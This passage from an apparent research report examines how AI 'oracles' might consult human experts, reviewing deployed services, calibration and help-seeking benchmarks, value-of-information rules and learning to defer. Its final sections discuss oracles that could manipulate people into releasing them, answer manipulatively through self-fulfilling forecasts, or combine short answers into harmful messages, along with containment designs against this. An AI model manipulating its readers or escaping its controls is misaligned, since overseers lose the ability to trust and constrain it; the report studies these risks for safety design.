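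Pearl also sells a software interface that lets other companies add its experts to their own products. A company could presumably use it to send every draft to an expert before showing the customer anything, which would be expert contact in the full sense. However, all of this comes from Pearl's own publicity, which doesn't establish how often the experts catch a mistake.

### Interviews with specialists

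The market research company AlphaSense already uses an AI interviewer, launched in August 2025, to hold live conversations with experts (AlphaSense, 2025). According to *AI Led Expert Calls FAQs*, the client picks a vetted expert from AlphaSense's pool and agrees on five to ten topics with the company's staff. The system then telephones the expert. Some clients supply the exact questions, while others give only a few topics and let the system decide how to word the questions, when to probe and when to move on.

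The client's compliance officer must acknowledge the use of an AI interviewer before the company looks for experts. Software and staff review the transcript afterwards, partly to keep out confidential information that could affect a share price. The client can't listen in or prompt the system during the call, so nobody on the client's side sees a follow-up question before the expert hears it. AlphaSense says more than 95 per cent of the experts enjoyed the experience and would do it again, though it has an obvious interest in the figure.

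If the pharmacist's question went through such a service, the hospital would choose the cardiologist and the AI would conduct the interview. The AI would collect the cardiologist's views rather than test a draft answer against them. AlphaSense charges the same for an AI-led call as for one the client conducts, the expert's hourly rate plus $75 for transcription, so automating the interview saves the client time but doesn't reduce the expert's fee.

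### Strangers for hire

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes how an agent can search for workers by skill, location and hourly rate, book one, and pay through an escrow account. The agent can also post a paid task, called a bounty, and wait for applicants. It can therefore choose the person and write the request, and the agent's operator decides whether to approve either.

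It is hard to tell how much of the hiring is done by agents. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 bounties on 20 February and found that 99 of them, or 32.7 per cent, came through software connections rather than the website. A person can use such a connection too, so this doesn't prove that an agent acted alone. One account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, posted pieces of its own work, but the researchers couldn't rule out a human operator. The site's labels didn't help, since it labelled 300 of the 303 bounties as posted by a human, including all 99 that came through software connections.

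*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May and found only 72 whose labels named an agent or bot, from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled, and two rival marketplaces had one listing between them. Workers are plentiful by comparison. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, by the platform's own count.

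The work is mostly physical. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the site of its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, mentions photographing shops, recording household chores to train robots and picking up supplies. One task that JURIST describes is checking whether a shop's address exists, which uses a person to verify a fact. Mehta and Deshkumar classified 12 bounties as reconnaissance and verification, with a median price of $10, and counted this category among the site's security risks.

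These agents, or the people behind them, are paying for someone's physical presence in the right place, and hardly ever for expert judgement. This market fits Yudkowsky's 2012 observation that designers bring people in mainly where machines can't yet do something.

### Which steps are routine?

| System | Step | Who picks the person | Who writes the question | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
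| WebGPT (2021) | 2 | Contacts nobody | – | – |
| Research assistants (from 2025) | 2–3 | Asks its own user | The system | Nobody |
| Google's calls for customers (2025) | 5 | Search rankings | The system, from the user's form | The user |
| Google's checks of hours and stock | 5, partly 6 | Google | Google | No user |
| AMIE with physician sign-off (2025 study) | 4 | The study team | The system, as a draft to review | Nobody, but the physician approves what reaches the patient |
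| JustAnswer's add-ons (2024) | 3–4 | The company's network | The user, who forwards an answer | The user |
| AlphaSense's interviewer (2025) | 4 | The client, from a pool | The client and staff set topics; the system words the rest | The client's compliance officer agrees to the method |
| RentAHuman (2026) | 5–6 | The agent, or a person behind it | The same | Whoever runs the agent, if anyone |

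Some of these placements are debatable. JustAnswer's experts belong at step 4, for example, but it is the user who contacts them.

Question-answering systems now routinely read documents and ask users to clarify. Consulting appointed experts is a commercial service in market research but still experimental in medicine. Step 5 is routine in the United States for prices, stock and opening hours, but the evidence from RentAHuman is too limited to show that agents routinely choose people to hire. Parts of step 6 exist, since agents can pay people and Google can call again to keep its listings up to date. None of these systems negotiates a fee with an expert or keeps a specialist inquiry open for months.

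Google skipped step 4 for its calls. No one drew up a list of approved pet groomers, because the question is simple and a call to the wrong groomer wastes only a few minutes. Companies seem to have let systems choose freely whom to contact where mistakes do little harm, and to have kept people in charge of that choice where specialists are involved.

No deployed system described here chooses its own experts to verify an answer. AlphaSense's interviewer comes close because it talks to specialists, and Google's calls come close because they check facts, but a system would have to do both and also judge who is qualified. It is hard to be sure that no such system exists, because a company could connect the parts privately. Software for finding, messaging and paying people already exists, so the missing part is mostly judgement and somebody's willingness to rely on it.

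### Were tools the default?

Karnofsky's prediction that tools would be the default can't strictly be judged until people agree that AGI has arrived. As a prediction of what companies would build before then, it looked good for about a decade and has looked steadily worse since. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one contributor credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen was ultimately winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

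Of Karnofsky's two short programs, most of the systems here still end like the tool, by displaying a result. Deep research displays a report, Google's price calls end in an email, and AlphaSense delivers a transcript. They differ from the tool at an earlier step, because they collect the data that Karnofsky took as given. He had set aside programs that collect their own data, so this difference falls outside his argument rather than refuting it. However, Google's help page for businesses also covers calls that book appointments, and in those calls the system does carry out the action.

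The reasons companies give are mostly about saving labour. Stein advertised the calls as a way to get prices "without you needing to pick up the phone", and AlphaSense sells its interviewer as scalable and efficient. Calling can also get today's price when no web page lists it, so the answers may well be better too. But customers could always have made that call themselves, and Google was offering to save them the effort.

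## What must a system be able to do to consult an expert well?

Software can already find, message and pay people, but to consult a cardiologist well, an oracle would also need to notice that its answer may be wrong, judge whether asking is worthwhile, choose someone who knows the subject, ask a clear, neutral question, and weigh the reply. Most of the recent tests of language models cover the first two abilities. In these tests, the models usually question a program that stands in for a person, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they would consult specialists.

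### Noticing that an answer may be wrong

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 70 per cent confidence, about 70 of them are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time.

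The gap depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles from a law school admission test and underconfident about easy science questions. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues also had the models predict a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and state the chance that the prediction was close. For predictions that had to fall within a year of the truth, the models put this chance at 34.2 per cent on average, but it was actually 9.6 per cent. People show the same pattern. This is a problem for consulting experts, because a system most needs an expert on hard questions, where its confidence is most inflated.

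On the lifespan questions, the stated confidence of models built to reason at length differed from their accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for the ordinary chat models. But reasoning has not removed this gap in frontier models. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only nine (10.3 per cent).

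That result probably exaggerates the overconfidence, since a model that picks its own problems will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated. The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or higher, and five of the other 70. If a hospital can afford 20 consultations a month, its oracle needs only a good ranking to send the 20 most doubtful answers to a cardiologist, but it needs accurate probabilities to decide about each answer separately.

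A hospital can't solve the problem just by buying the most accurate model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, although two models beat the human tester. Good average calibration may also hide large errors. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed decisions to a human. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 per cent and its actual accuracy was 78 per cent, but for particular kinds of case the estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

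Part of the trouble may be how models report their confidence. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of the models it examined contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence the models state. Steering the models' stated confidence to match the internal signal made that stated confidence considerably more accurate. This requires access to a model's internals, which most hospitals don't have.

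A system may also need to investigate before it can notice what information it lacks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took a set of programming tasks and removed or obscured several necessary pieces of information in each. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of these gaps when it could inspect the database, and about 11 per cent when it had only the task description. The pharmacist's oracle would likewise have to open both the handbook and the trial to discover that neither gives the doses.

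### Asking whenever two answers remain plausible

A system with poor calibration can still follow a rule for asking that has a statistical guarantee. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to build such a rule for robots that get their plans from a language model. In their standard example, an owner tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

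The language model first proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. An option counts as plausible if its score reaches a cut-off, which the researchers set beforehand using 400 example situations they had collected. They marked the correct option in each, recorded the model's score for it, and chose a cut-off low enough that the correct option reaches it in the desired share of examples, such as 85 per cent, with a small correction for the limited sample size. If only one option is plausible, the robot carries it out. If several are, it asks a person to choose.

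For example, suppose the cut-off for the pharmacist's oracle is 0.10, and it scores "safe at low doses" at 0.60, "unsafe at any dose" at 0.30 and everything else below 0.10. Two answers remain plausible, so the oracle asks. If ε is the failure rate that the operator will tolerate, the guarantee is

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

This holds however bad the model's scores are, because bad scores lead to a lower cut-off, larger sets and more questions. In tests with a kitchen robot, a version of Google's PaLM 2 needed help in 67 per cent of cases to plan correctly 87 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 needed help in 86 per cent to do equally well. Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, the rule reduced human help by 10 to 24 per cent compared with rival methods.

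The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. A hospital could collect 400 past questions, but a question about a newly approved drug might resemble none of them. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so it could hold overall while the system does badly on rare drug combinations.

Ren and colleagues also have to assume that the person always chooses correctly in order to turn a guarantee about the set into a guarantee about the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for their robots, which mostly ask people about their own preferences, but a cardiologist can be wrong about a drug interaction. If the set contains the right answer 85 per cent of the time and the expert chooses wrongly in up to another 10 per cent of cases, the guaranteed success rate falls to 75 per cent.

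### What is a reply worth?

The conformal rule ignores what a mistake would cost and what the expert charges. The usual way to take both into account is to calculate the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first, before subtracting the cost of learning it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea from 1960s decision theory to language models that can question their users. Let b stand for the system's current probabilities, and V(b) for the expected value of the best decision it can make with them. If it asks question q and receives reply y, its probabilities change to b_y. The value of the question is then

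VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum covers every possible reply. The system should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose that the pharmacist's question has a yes-or-no answer and the system is 70 per cent sure of "yes". An expert is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering immediately has an expected value of 0.70. If the system asks, the expert will say "yes" with probability 0.66 (0.63 correct and 0.03 mistaken), and the system should then answer "yes". The expert will say "no" with probability 0.34 (0.27 correct and 0.07 mistaken), and the system should then switch to "no". Its answer will be right with probability 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90. Asking therefore adds 0.20 to the expected value, and the system should ask if the downsides of asking come to less than that on the same scale.

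Now suppose the system is 95 per cent sure that the answer is "yes". There is a 0.095 probability that the expert says "no" and the true answer is "yes", and a 0.045 probability that the expert says "no" and the true answer is "no". "Yes" therefore remains the better answer whatever the expert says, so asking is worth nothing.

That changes if a wrong answer has a value of −9 and the system can abstain for a value of 0. At 95 per cent confidence, answering immediately is worth 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.50. If the system asks and the expert agrees, it answers "yes", which contributes 0.855 − (0.005 × 9) = 0.81 to the expected value. If the expert disagrees, neither answer is likely enough to be right, so the system abstains and contributes 0. Asking therefore raises the expected value by 0.31, from 0.50 to 0.81. The expert is useful despite being less accurate than the system, because the system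 can abstain when they disagree.

An overconfident system undervalues consultation. Suppose it states 95 per cent confidence but is right in only 70 per cent of such cases. With the simple payoffs, it calculates that asking is worth nothing, so it answers at once and loses the 0.20 it could have gained. With the expensive mistakes, it calculates that asking is worth 0.31, so it won't ask if a consultation costs 0.50. But answering at once is really worth 0.70 − (0.30 × 9) = −2.00, while asking, and abstaining if the expert says "no", would be worth 0.63 − (0.03 × 9) = 0.36. The consultation it declined was therefore worth 2.36. An underconfident system, by contrast, pays for replies it doesn't need.

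Simpler rules compare the system's confidence with a fixed threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the penalty for passing the case to a human, a calibrated system should pass it on whenever its confidence is below 75 per cent. They assume the human is infallible. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a senior colleague who is right only with probability q. If the penalty is γ for asking and L for an error, the system should ask at the last step of a task when its confidence is below q − γ/L. *CAPTURE* (2026) derives much the same rule for questions to a user. Both assume that whoever is asked determines the outcome. Under these rules, a system that is 95 per cent sure would never consult an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and would miss the gain of 0.31. Threshold rules are therefore better suited to deferral,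 where the system hands over the case, than to expert contact, where it can compare the reply with its own answer and hold back if they conflict.

Dong and colleagues tried the full calculation with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model lists the possibilities with a probability for each, generates possible replies to a closed question, and estimates how each reply would change the probabilities. The tasks included guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease from records of real doctor-patient conversations, with a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the probabilities come from the model, so overconfidence would distort this method as it does the worked example.

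### Too few questions, and too many

Models often ask too little when left to decide for themselves. HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks with missing information, half database queries and half software engineering, and lets the model question a simulated colleague who has that information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when Trinh and colleagues supplied everything at the start, but only 39.3 per cent when it had to work out what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0 to 17.3 per cent and asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on deliberately vague office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

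Other experiments show models asking for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions, with consulting an expert as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 point whoever supplied it, and consulting the expert incurred a fee and a charge for waiting. At the highest charge, 1.5 points, even a correct reply from the expert left the model with −0.5 at best, while its own wrong answer would have scored 0, so asking was the worse choice however unsure the model was. All seven models still asked, in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of cases. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time at this charge. Introducing a small charge made several of the seven models ask more often than when the expert was free.

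You et al. turned off the main models' reasoning mode, which may account for some of this. In a separate exercise, all seven models could almost always tell which of two numbers was larger. But they picked the more profitable action only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of the time when the prompt stated both accuracies and the cost, compared with 83.4 to 99.7 per cent when it supplied both expected scores. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in combining the accuracies and the cost, although at least one model also often misread the accuracy that the prompt stated for it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 64.7 per cent of the time with minimal reasoning and no mention of costs, and 87.1 per cent with more reasoning and the costs stated.

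The findings that models ask too little and that they ask too much are compatible. In HiL-Bench, the model has to find each gap as it works, whereas You and colleagues displayed the expert as an option beside every question. Models apparently overlook gaps that nobody has pointed out and overuse an expert who is offered to them. If a hospital only gave a model a button for writing to a cardiologist, the model might therefore send many needless letters and still fail to send some that were needed.

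In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give another reason to avoid needless asking. They argue that a system that always delegates a kind of task will never learn to do it. Partly for that reason, they think a system should use outside help only when it can't complete a task reliably by reasoning. Their argument about learning applies to systems that learn from practice, but an oracle trained on the experts' replies might learn more by asking. Their criterion also depends on what counts as reliable. Calculating the value of information makes this explicit by including how much harm a mistake would do.

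Training can improve a model's decisions about asking. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions about real gaps, and it got better at both asking and completing tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to write out the expected costs before deciding, after which it chose correctly almost every time. But the prompts told the model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, and without this information its score fell to about 84 per cent. The training had therefore taught it to calculate whether to ask more than to recognise its own errors. In a study by You and colleagues, training cut the losses from bad decisions by 59 to 87 per cent, but the trained models became less consistent across situations where asking had the same expected score.

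### Finding who knows

If the system needs a fact that a report omits, it can ask the report's author. It is harder to find someone who can judge whether a handbook's warning applies to a particular patient, because a physician's publications show what they have studied but not how often they are right.

Research on learning to defer offers a method for cases where the expert has a track record. Madras and colleagues developed the idea in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a way to train such a system from samples of an expert's past decisions. It has two parts, a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to pass the case to the expert. In the simplest version, training tries to minimise

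P(the system keeps the case and is wrong) + P(the system passes the case on and the expert is wrong).

The best policy is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right. The classifier's uncertainty is not enough reason to pass a case on, because the expert may be no better at it. Under this policy, the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert tends to get wrong.

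*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) are two papers on choosing among several experts. For example, one of the hospital's three specialists might be right about 90 per cent of questions on heart rhythm but only 60 per cent of those involving kidney disease, while a colleague is right about 80 per cent of both. If a patient has failing kidneys, the system should write to the colleague. These methods were designed for handing cases over, but an oracle could use the same estimates of accuracy to decide whom to question.

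To make those estimates, the system needs many past decisions by each expert and some way to tell which were correct. The hospital could build such a record for its own three specialists, but not for a physician abroad who once published a case report. Learning to defer therefore helps much more with experts the operator has appointed than with strangers the system finds itself.

Language models also make poor use of information about expertise. In the experiment by You and colleagues, some prompts described the expert as right 60 per cent of the time and others as right 95 per cent. When consultation was free, the higher accuracy should have increased the models' requests for help by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual change ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. A model that barely responds to a stated difference between a mediocre expert and an excellent one will probably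 do no better when it has to infer the difference from a CV.

An operator could take this decision away from the model. You and colleagues also had eight models either answer trivia questions or pass them to another language model, which served as the expert. They then kept all the answers the same and used a simple rule outside the models to choose between them by expected score. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It worked about as well when it used only each model's overall accuracy, with no estimate of confidence on the particular question. A hospital's software could apply a similar rule to its list of specialists. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can pick the right human specialist without a preset list.

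### Putting the question

After choosing a cardiologist, the system must decide what to ask. A question is useful if its answer could change the advice. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or assigning nurses. A simulated operator held several facts that were missing from the records. Some changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference to it. For instance, a rule that one vehicle must return by 10:00 might force a new route, while a similar deadline for a second vehicle might not affect the plan.

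Tang and colleagues decided which facts mattered by using a solver to find the safest plan for someone who did not know whether a given fact was true, then calculating how badly that plan could turn out. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, there is no reason to ask about it. This measure resembles the value of information but uses the worst case instead of the average, so it needs no probabilities. By the same reasoning, the oracle should ask the trial's author about the timing of the doses only if some possible answer would change what it tells the pharmacist.

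The models hardly distinguished the facts that mattered from similar ones that didn't. The three that asked regularly, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, learned 39 to 52 per cent of the former and 32 to 41 per cent of the latter. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task, on one group of larger tasks, it learned only 37 per cent of the important facts. It was the best model tested, but its first plan was unworkable in 58 per cent of all tasks. When the models had every fact from the start, their first plans failed in only 5 to 28 per cent of tasks.

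The operator in these tests answered only questions about specific objects, so "any other constraints?" got no information. This restriction stops a model from obtaining everything with one general question, but it also makes the test less like a consultation, where an open question to a cardiologist might reveal a danger the system had never considered. A system writing to an expert might sensibly ask its specific question first and then ask whether anything else would change the advice.

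People's replies can also be less informative than designers expect. Tang and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the operator in 79 sessions. When the model proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the human replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user left out the fact only 7 per cent of the time. The volunteers were not specialists, but busy specialists may well be just as terse. If the oracle sends a draft and asks for a verdict, it should also ask for the reason, and may need a second letter to get it.

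Neutral wording has received less attention than relevance. Ren and colleagues' robots use a reasonable format, in which they list the plausible options and can include "an option not listed here". The oracle could do the same without saying which answer it favours, to avoid leading the cardiologist.

### Weighing one reply or several

The worked example's rule for weighing a single reply is easier to extend when expressed in odds. If the system is 70 per cent sure that the answer is "yes", the odds are 7 to 3. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the correct answer is "yes" as when it is "no". A "yes" from this expert therefore multiplies the odds by 9, giving 21 to 1, or a probability of about 95 per cent. A "no" divides the odds by 9, lowering the probability of "yes" to about 21 per cent.

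With several experts, the system multiplies or divides the odds once for each reply. Suppose this expert says "yes" and another, who is right 75 per cent of the time, says "no". The second reply divides the odds by 3, since 75 per cent is three times 25 per cent. The result is (7/3) × 9 ÷ 3 = 7, so "yes" has a probability of 87.5 per cent. If the two experts were equally reliable, their replies would cancel out. A simple majority vote ignores both the experts' records and what the system had already learned.

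Before combining conflicting replies, the system should find out why they conflict, for example by asking a follow-up question. Two cardiologists may disagree because only one is assuming normal kidney function, in which case both could be right and the average of their answers would be useless. Or they may disagree because one has seen a recent trial while the other is relying on the handbook.

The multiplication is valid only if the experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose that two cardiologists, each right 90 per cent of the time, both say "no". If they reached their views separately, the probability of "yes" falls from 70 per cent to under 3 per cent. If both looked up the answer in the same handbook, the second reply adds no information, and the probability should stay at 21 per cent, where the first reply left it. A system that treats the two replies as independent in that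 case will be far too confident in the answer "no".

Statisticians express this overlap as an effective number of experts. Suppose that n equally accurate experts each estimate the highest safe dose, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for identical mistakes. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5, and a hundred are worth slightly less than two. The oracle would thus gain more from one specialist with a different source of evidence, such as a hospital's own records, than from dozens who have read the same paper. It should ask each of them what their opinion rests on. The system itself may have learned from the same handbook, and then even a single expert who agrees with it provides less confirmation than the formula for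 independent replies implies.

There is little evidence on how well language models do this weighing. You and colleagues mention earlier work in which models responded differently to advice that supported them than to advice that opposed them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, found that how much a system deferred to false findings depended on their supposed source, although its comparison of sources was not clean. Because sources differ in reliability, this is a fault only if the system's trust doesn't match their track records.

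### How often do experts miss a mistake?

The calculations so far assume an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the system has concluded. An expert who sees the system's draft may be much less reliable. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings. The researchers made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

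A trial in lung pathology suggests the opposite. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings with AI assistance, of which 120 displayed a wrong prediction. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The two results are hard to compare directly, because the trial's errors were rare and made by the model itself, while Dratsch and colleagues planted errors in nearly a third of cases. The pathologists may also have found wrong predictions easier to spot. An expert's accuracy as a checker seems to depend heavily on the task and the kind of error, so a hospital would have to measure it for its own questions.

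Written drafts may be harder to check than ratings. *One note in three* (2026), a study of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. The vendor has an interest in that comparison, and some of the reviewer's extra findings may have been false alarms. But the comparison is consistent with the results for AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, where physicians' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it.

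*AI Consilium* (2026) also summarises three randomised trials that compared physicians using AI with the AI alone. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, it improved their treatment decisions, but they took longer. In the third, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three, which shows that adding an expert to a capable system doesn't guarantee a better answer. The trials don't settle whether consulting a physician would improve an oracle's answers, because the oracle would weigh the physician's reply itself, whereas the physicians in the trials made the final decision.

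In the earlier example, the system is 95 per cent sure, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 9, and an independent opinion is worth 0.31. If the expert instead sees the draft, never rejects a correct one, and catches a wrong one as often as the very experienced radiologists did, the consultation is worth about 0.23. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate, it is worth about 0.10. A hospital could avoid some of this drop in value by having the oracle ask for the cardiologist's opinion before revealing its own, but the cardiologist would take longer to form an opinion from scratch than to approve a draft.

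## How does contacting experts change what an oracle is rewarded for?

A system may have all the skills to consult a cardiologist and still write them bad letters, because its training rewarded something other than finding the truth. Developers score a system's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not they intended it. Accuracy is the obvious thing to score in an oracle, but this can go wrong even if the oracle never contacts anybody, because an answer can change the thing it describes.

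### Predictions that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

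f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An announcement of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be accurate once made, because f(p) equals p at each of those values. An honest forecaster could give any of the three, and the facts about the bank don't determine which.

Forecasters are usually scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best average score when they report what they believe. One such rule counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, and sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasts don't affect outcomes, and in this example they do. Announcing 60 per cent carries an expected penalty of 0.24, while 10 and 90 per cent carry only 0.09 each, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. The lowest expected penalty, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which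 raises the true chance to 94.6 per cent. An oracle that minimised its penalty would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to ruin a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10 per cent.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring report is inaccurate in some cases, even when only one prediction would be accurate if reported. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like if the forecast has limited influence. They show that this is impossible for questions with three or more possible outcomes.

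Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme version of the worry in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Human life is hard to predict, so a very powerful oracle that steered the world towards predictability might favour a world without living people. This scenario is speculative, but the bank example doesn't require a very powerful oracle, only readers who trust the newspaper.

The oracle mostly can't affect the answer to the pharmacist's question, because whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. But the hospital might also ask whether the handbook will withdraw its warning within a year. That depends on the handbook's editors, who can read the oracle's predictions and letters.

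### Hiding the answer, or shortening it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs for an oracle whose answers might manipulate people. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, earns the highest possible reward if it escapes its box, and could give at least one answer that would lead somebody to release it.

The first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows.

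1. The operator asks about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. A random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and pays a reward according to a proper scoring rule.

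The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is the scoring rule. The oracle gains nothing by trying to talk someone into releasing it, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. It does best by giving its honest estimate of what F will be if its answer stays hidden. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system.

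The design makes answers less useful when they affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was public, the company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden predictions, but not on public ones. A public prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because it would have raised the company's profit to 10.5, but training did not reward the network for making it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the approach for this reason. Anyone who has read the answer knows that it was not hidden, so the answer describes a situation they aren't in.

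The automatic system also needs an outcome to measure. An oracle can learn to predict whether a treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. And the operator must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to do much the same thing by rewording the question and asking again. They also point out that two companies might each have a counterfactual oracle and ask both about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle would predict what happens if its own answer is hidden but people read the other's, so the two could settle on a self-fulfilling price.

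The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, picks its answer from a short list that people have already judged safe, such as "yes" and "no", and people do read this answer. The reward must depend only on the current answer, because an oracle that planned ahead could combine individually safe answers into something dangerous. The same problem arises with several oracles. If people trust no message longer than five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits, they might ask two oracles for five bits each. Together, the two halves could form a harmful message, unless the operator can check and reward the first half before requesting the second.

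A short list of answers doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. An oracle that is limited to naming one stock from a list can still make that stock rise by naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

### Where the incentive lies

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to see what the counterfactual design does. A causal influence diagram has separate nodes for an agent's decision, the relevant facts about the world and the agent's reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an "intervention incentive" on a node if it could get more reward by controlling that node. In a diagram with one decision, this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows still leads from the node to the reward after we remove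 any information that is useless for the decision.

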